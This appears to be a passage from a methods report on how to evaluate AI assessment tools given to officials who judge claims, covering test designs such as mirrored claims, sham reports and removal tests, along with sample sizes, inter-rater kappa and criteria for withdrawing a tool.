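If a test uses a realistic proportion of true claims, such as 95%, an official who judges 40 claims sees only two false ones, so that official's F can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One solution is to run two tests. The first uses 20 true and 20 false claims and measures discrimination. The second uses 38 true and two false claims, with different false claims for different officials, and measures how many true claims the whole group rejects in roughly normal conditions. In the second test, researchers should analyse the group with a statistical model that allows for differences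 between officials and between claims, because pooling answers from officials with different thresholds can make discrimination look worse than it is.

The number of officials depends on the size of effect worth detecting. For two separate groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + z(power))² / effect²

where the effect is in standard deviations of the officials' scores, the power is the chance of detecting it, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.30 with 80% power requires about 175 officials per group. An effect of 0.17, the average gain in discrimination after the misinformation games, requires about 540. Seabrooke and colleagues needed only 147 people to detect an effect of 0.30 with 95% power because they compared each person's scores before and after the game. That design is cheaper, but without a control group it cannot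 separate the effect of a tool from the effect of practice.

Officials should rate how likely each claim is to be true instead of only accepting or rejecting it, so that researchers can draw ROC curves and check the officials' calibration. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so officials have to lean one way. In the analysis of prebunking studies, researchers treated midpoint answers as missing and lost about 28% of participants to missing data. But an even scale also makes officials who have no idea pretend to lean, so a separate "cannot judge" button is useful, as long as researchers report how often each group presses it.

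Before the trial, researchers should publish which measure they will use to decide whether the tool worked. Discrimination is the natural choice, but they should also report response bias and the number of true claims readers reject.

Evaluations should also record how long each judgement takes. Suppose a tool adds 40 seconds per claim and readers check 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. The tool adds about 11 hours of work and reduces the number of false claims accepted from 30 to 20. That is a little over an hour for each additional false claim caught, which may be worthwhile for a ministerial briefing but not for routine email.

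## Testing for steering, consistency and dependence

A tool can pass an accuracy test and still steer people because, as Karnatak and colleagues point out, a correct answer doesn't show why someone gave it. If 60 officials accept a true claim because the notice above it quotes a supporting passage, and 40 because the notice looks official, the test counts 100 correct answers. An equally official-looking notice above a false claim could mislead those 40.

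To find out what changed people's minds, researchers can vary one thing and hold the rest fixed.

| Test | What researchers vary | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped evidence | The findings, in the same layout | Partly, on a simulated fact-checker |
| Mirrored claims | The direction of the claim, with the same record | A proposal for assessment tools |
| Sham tool | Whether the report contains any information | On explanations of AI advice, but not on an assessment tool |
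| Repeat assessment | The person or program run that does the assessing | On RoB 2; a proposal for the Epistemic Suite |
| Removal | Whether people still have the tool | On a persuasive chatbot |
| Shared errors | Whether everyone uses the same tool | A proposal, though one fact-checking experiment is relevant |

### Swapping the evidence

In the simplest test, half the officials see the notice as written, with a 4% difference among all enrolled pupils that may be due to chance. The other half see the same notice with an invented result of 11% and a range of 6% to 16%. If officials use the evidence, those who see the second version should be more confident that the programme works. If both groups are about equally confident, something other than the figures is determining their confidence. The researchers must tell everyone afterwards which result was invented.

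Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, similarly varied the reasons given for a verdict. They asked 300 Americans to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), showed them a verdict from a simulated AI fact-checker, and asked them to rate again. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw a bad explanation, which was vague, supported the opposite conclusion or discussed something irrelevant, such as cats when the statement was about people. A third saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

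On average across the ten statements, 58% of people moved towards the verdict when they saw it alone, 60% when it came with a bad explanation and 69% when it came with a plausible one. Of the people who saw bad explanations, 42% complained in their comments about the quality of the advice, yet this group moved about as often as people who saw no explanation. Trust in the system was only weakly related to how far people moved, so asking them whether they trusted it would not have predicted these shifts well.

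The experiment had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing a verdict, so some of the change in ratings may be drift towards the middle of the scale. People can also reasonably give some weight to a verdict from a system that might be right. An assessment tool gives no verdict, so the figures don't show how much its findings would change people's judgments.

Researchers can also record which evidence people use. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations don't prove that lowering trust would make people use the evidence more, but they suggest that designers should be wary of high trust ratings for a tool meant to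 get people to look at evidence.

### Mirrored claims

In a mirrored-claim test, researchers attach the same record of how a claim was produced and passed on to two opposite claims. Some officials judge "A 2024 trial found the reading programme raised scores" and others judge "A 2024 trial found the reading programme did not raise scores". Officials in both groups first rate how likely their claim is. They then see the record, which shows that the assistant named no source and that a colleague cut the next sentence, and rate the claim again.

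| Claim | Average belief before | Average belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raised scores" | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| "Did not raise scores" | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

In these invented results, the two groups started from the same belief and saw the same record, so the record cannot explain the 15-point gap. If 100 officials judged each claim and their individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 8 to 22 points.

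Equal starting beliefs are important because the same evidence can move different beliefs by different amounts. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 lowers a belief of 50% by 17 percentage points, to 33%, but lowers a belief of 10% by only 5 points. If two groups started at 50% and 10%, their changes would therefore differ by 12 points even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing claims that people find equally likely beforehand, or by comparing changes in log odds.

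The record also has to give equal reason to doubt both claims. The colleague's actual request, "Find evidence that the programme works", is unsuitable because it invites one of the two answers. A neutral question such as "What did the trial find?" is better. Even then, assistants may invent successful trials more often than unsuccessful ones, which would justify more doubt about "raised scores". A safer pair of claims about two unfamiliar programmes is "Pupils on programme A scored higher than pupils on programme B" and the reverse.

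A gap shows that something other than the evidence affected the officials, but the cause could be their own preferences. To measure the tool's contribution, the researchers can give other officials the same facts in plain text. If the gap is 6 points with plain text and 15 with the notice, the notice's layout and wording add 9 points.

The test cannot detect steering that affects both claims equally. For example, a red banner that lowered belief in each by 20 points would leave no gap.

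### Sham reports

A sham tool can reveal that kind of steering. It shows people a report that looks real but contains nothing relevant to the claim, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

The idea has a history outside computing. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, researchers asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researchers had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if told the researchers were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

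In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw an empty explanation and four of the ten who saw a real one. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern.

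With such small groups, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as none against four about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also had some content. It promised the "best result" with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the four people who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Eiband and colleagues conclude only that researchers should compare explanations with empty ones as well as with none.

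Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles to measure satisfaction and learning separately. After a mistake, some players saw the recommended move with an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others saw a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Players were about equally satisfied with both. But *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that those who had seen useful explanations did significantly better in a later test without explanations, a difference that a satisfaction survey would have missed.

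Sham citations can also raise trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), another version of the paper by Ding and colleagues, estimates that citations raised trust in an answer by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and that choosing the links at random reduced trust by 0.27. Random links would therefore still raise trust by about 0.13 points, a third of the full gain, though an estimate that small is uncertain.

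In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stand in for human readers and make 2,730 judgments of a program that forecasts a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and on one they seemed to make unreliable forecasts harder to spot. Based on a control with empty explanations, the researchers attributed a rise in confidence to the presence of text, whatever its content. The effect on confidence varied by task. When the language models had to estimate the size of the forecast's error, seeing the figures behind the forecast raised their average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81 out of 5. Adding the explanation raised it only to 3.92, an increase that chance could explain. Because no human readers were tested, these results are only a reason to run the same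 test on people.

Sham reports do not always raise trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation. Researchers therefore need a separate sham for each tool, because they can't assume the size or direction of the effect and subtract it.

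Telling people that a tool uses AI can raise their expectations of it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed that AI was supporting an input device expected to perform better with it but performed no better. A trial should therefore ask officials what they expect from the tool, and describe the sham and real versions in the same words.

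For the memo, a sham notice could have the usual heading and typeface but contain only true, irrelevant facts: "The assistant's answer has two sentences and 20 words. The assistant wrote it in English." Suppose average belief in a set of claims is 60% with no notice, 52% with the sham and 40% with the real notice. Then about 8 points of the 20-point drop come from seeing a notice at all. The designer should look for the cause in the heading, layout or introduction, and revise the notice until the sham has almost no effect.

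### Whether two assessors agree

The choice of assessor can also steer the official's conclusion. If two people apply the same questions to the same memo and produce different reports, the conclusion depends partly on whose report the official reads.

The share of cases on which two assessors agree makes a method look better than it is, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

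κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each flag 70% of passages and agree on 80% of them. If they flagged passages at random, both would flag 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and neither would flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so pₑ is 58%. Then

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The correction for chance is larger when assessors give nearly everything the same answer. Two people who each flagged 95% of passages at random would agree on 90.5% of them and have a kappa of zero. In *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database*, reviewers agreed 66.7% of the time on each of two questions, but kappa was 0.45 for one and 0.31 for the other.

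Even experienced assessors with detailed instructions can disagree widely. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply RoB 2 to one result from each of 70 trials. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| How researchers assigned people to groups | 0.45 |
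| Departures from the planned treatment, for the effect of being assigned to it | 0.04 |
| Departures from the planned treatment, for the effect of adhering to it | 0.21 |
| Missing data | 0.22 |
| Selective reporting | 0.30 |
| Overall risk of bias | 0.16 |

The memo's 12% figure describes pupils who attended every session, so its rating would depend heavily on the question about adherence, where agreement was weak. The raters had medium to high expertise but did no practice exercise together beforehand, according to *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, a conference abstract on the same project.

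Practice and more specific instructions may help raters agree. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) reports an overall kappa of −0.15 when raters first assessed five trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. The raters then wrote instructions for answering each question in that review. Kappa rose to 0.11 on the same five trials and was 0.42 on the other 11. The average time per study fell from about 169 minutes to 41, though practising and writing the instructions had taken about 40 hours. Some of the 11 trials may have been easier to rate, so the instructions may not account for all of the improvement.

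Assessors are especially likely to disagree when information is missing. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two sets of reviewers applied the original Cochrane tool to 108 trials, and their overall kappa was 0.02. For 45 of the trials, the original reviewers rated the risk "high" and the outside reviewers rated it "unclear". An assessment tool needs a written rule, with examples, for when to report a fault and when to report missing information.

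### When a language model does the assessing

When a language model is the assessor, two runs of the same tool can disagree. The designer should run the tool many times on the same claims and records, and calculate agreement separately for each check. Kelly reports no such test for the Epistemic Suite.

Small differences between runs add up over a whole report. If two runs agree on each of eight independent checks 90% of the time, the complete reports will match only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), so two officials with the same memo would usually receive reports that differ on at least one check.

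Setting the temperature to zero would make the runs match more often, but it wouldn't make the findings any sounder. Lukassen and colleagues list known biases in models used as judges, including sensitivity to the order of the material and a preference for longer text and for text from their own model family. The designer should therefore vary details between runs that ought not to matter, such as which document comes first. If a finding disappears when the trial report is moved after the chat log, the designer should remove that check or give it to a person.

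A sensible-looking method can mislead people who follow it consistently, so agreement among its users does not show that it works. One example is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised for intelligence analysts. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. Like evaluative AI, the method is meant to stop people from looking only for support for their first idea.

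| Evidence | The programme works | It does not work | Likelihood ratio for "works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial found a clear gain | Consistent | Inconsistent | 10 |
| One school dropped the programme | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 |
| Several teachers disliked it | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.8 |
| Inconsistencies, or combined ratio | 2 | 1 | 6.4 |

If the three items are independent, an official who started at 50% should now be 86% sure that the programme works, even though a simple count favours "It does not work". Two analysts could fill in this table identically, with a kappa of 1, and both choose the less likely explanation. Weighting the evidence can avoid this mistake, but then the result depends on the weights. A designer who borrows the procedure still has to compare it with people's ordinary judgement on cases with known answers.

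### Judging after the tool is gone

People may also come to depend on a tool. To test for this, researchers can give the tool to half of a group of officials for a few months, take it away, and have everyone judge new claims without help.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a removal test on a chatbot. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot searched the web and tried to persuade people who had answered wrongly. Accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the conversations. On the new items, it was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because people missed more fakes. This appears to be the study that *Althea* cites, so the two should not be counted as separate evidence of skill loss.

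This apparent loss of skill may have been temporary, because people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly. The conversations may have left them tired or less careful for the next few minutes. All 67 participants used the chatbot, so the study can't show how a month of the same task would have affected people without it. Each round of judging also contained only a few items.

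Unlike the chatbot, which gave people the answer, an assessment tool leaves them to reach one themselves. This practice may protect their skills, but that needs testing, because officials who always receive a list of missing qualifications may stop looking for them. The removal test should therefore include claims with faults that the tool used to report, and measure how well people distinguish sound claims from faulty ones before and after a session with the tool.

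### When everyone makes the same mistake

A tool can improve each official's judgement without improving the department's. Suppose nine officials vote on each claim, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time.

Suppose that with a shared tool, each official is wrong only 20% of the time, but the tool misleads all nine at once on 10% of claims. If their other mistakes are still independent, the majority is almost always right on the remaining claims, so it is wrong about 10% of the time overall. That is the same error rate as before, even though each official's accuracy has risen by 10 points.

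Researchers can detect this by counting how often two officials are wrong about the same claim. Average accuracy alone would not reveal it. In the example, each official makes fewer mistakes, but the rate at which both are wrong about the same claim rises from 9% to 11%.

In the fact-checking experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues, a simulated system gave wrong verdicts on five statements. Beforehand, the majority in every group had been right about three of them. The majority was still right about all three when the wrong verdict came without an explanation, about two when it came with a bad explanation, and about none when it came with a plausible one. People who had disagreed for their own reasons ended up sharing the system's mistake, though five statements are too few for a general estimate.

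Writing aids could have a similar effect. Rani and colleagues cite research in which AI tools made people's writing styles more alike and people reported putting in less effort. They also cite work in which a chatbot's conversational strategy affected how people evaluated arguments in heated debates. Similar prose doesn't prove similar opinions, but if an assessment tool also drafted the official's advice to the minister, the official might adopt the draft's view. To check, researchers could have some officials write their own advice and others edit the tool's draft, then ask both groups privately what they think.

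Departments can limit shared errors by having some officials judge a claim before anyone sees the tool's report, as in the hybrid confirmation tree from *Beyond AI advice*. Some shared errors remain, because people tend to find the same cases difficult.

### When to withdraw the tool

Kelly's rules for suspending the Suite apply to one analysis at a time. A decision about the tool itself needs people outside the system and limits they set before the trial.

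| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Officials discriminate no better with the real report than with the sham | Withdraw the tool, because its findings add nothing |
| The mirrored-claim gap stays above the limit after a redesign | Withdraw it, even if average accuracy has improved |
| One check gives different findings on repeat runs | Remove that check |
| Officials judge worse after removal than officials who never had the tool | Withdraw it from routine use |
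| Shared errors make the department's decisions less accurate | Stop giving it to everyone who votes on a claim |

The second decision is the most disputable, because withdrawing a tool that steers people will cause some mistakes if the tool also helps them get more answers right. But the gain in accuracy depends on which claims are in the test. A notice that makes officials doubt good news will raise their accuracy while most good news is false, then lower it once good news is better supported. Officials couldn't tell that the notice's effect had changed, because it would look the same.

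Some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable. People who use calculators get worse at mental arithmetic, and few would give up calculators for that reason. But officials also hear claims in meetings where they can't use the tool, and somebody has to be able to notice, without its help, when the tool is wrong.

A tool doesn't pass the test just because its measured effect isn't statistically significant. With only 20 officials judging each mirrored claim, and the same spread of individual changes as before, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so the trial could easily miss a gap of 15. Lukassen and colleagues decide in advance what range of effects is too small to matter, then check how much of the estimate falls within it. For one of their comparisons, only 35% did, far too little to conclude that the explanations had no effect. If a department sets a limit of 5 points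 for the mirrored-claim gap, it needs at least 192 officials per claim to rule out a larger one, even if the measured gap is zero. Until it has that many, it should use the tool only in trials.
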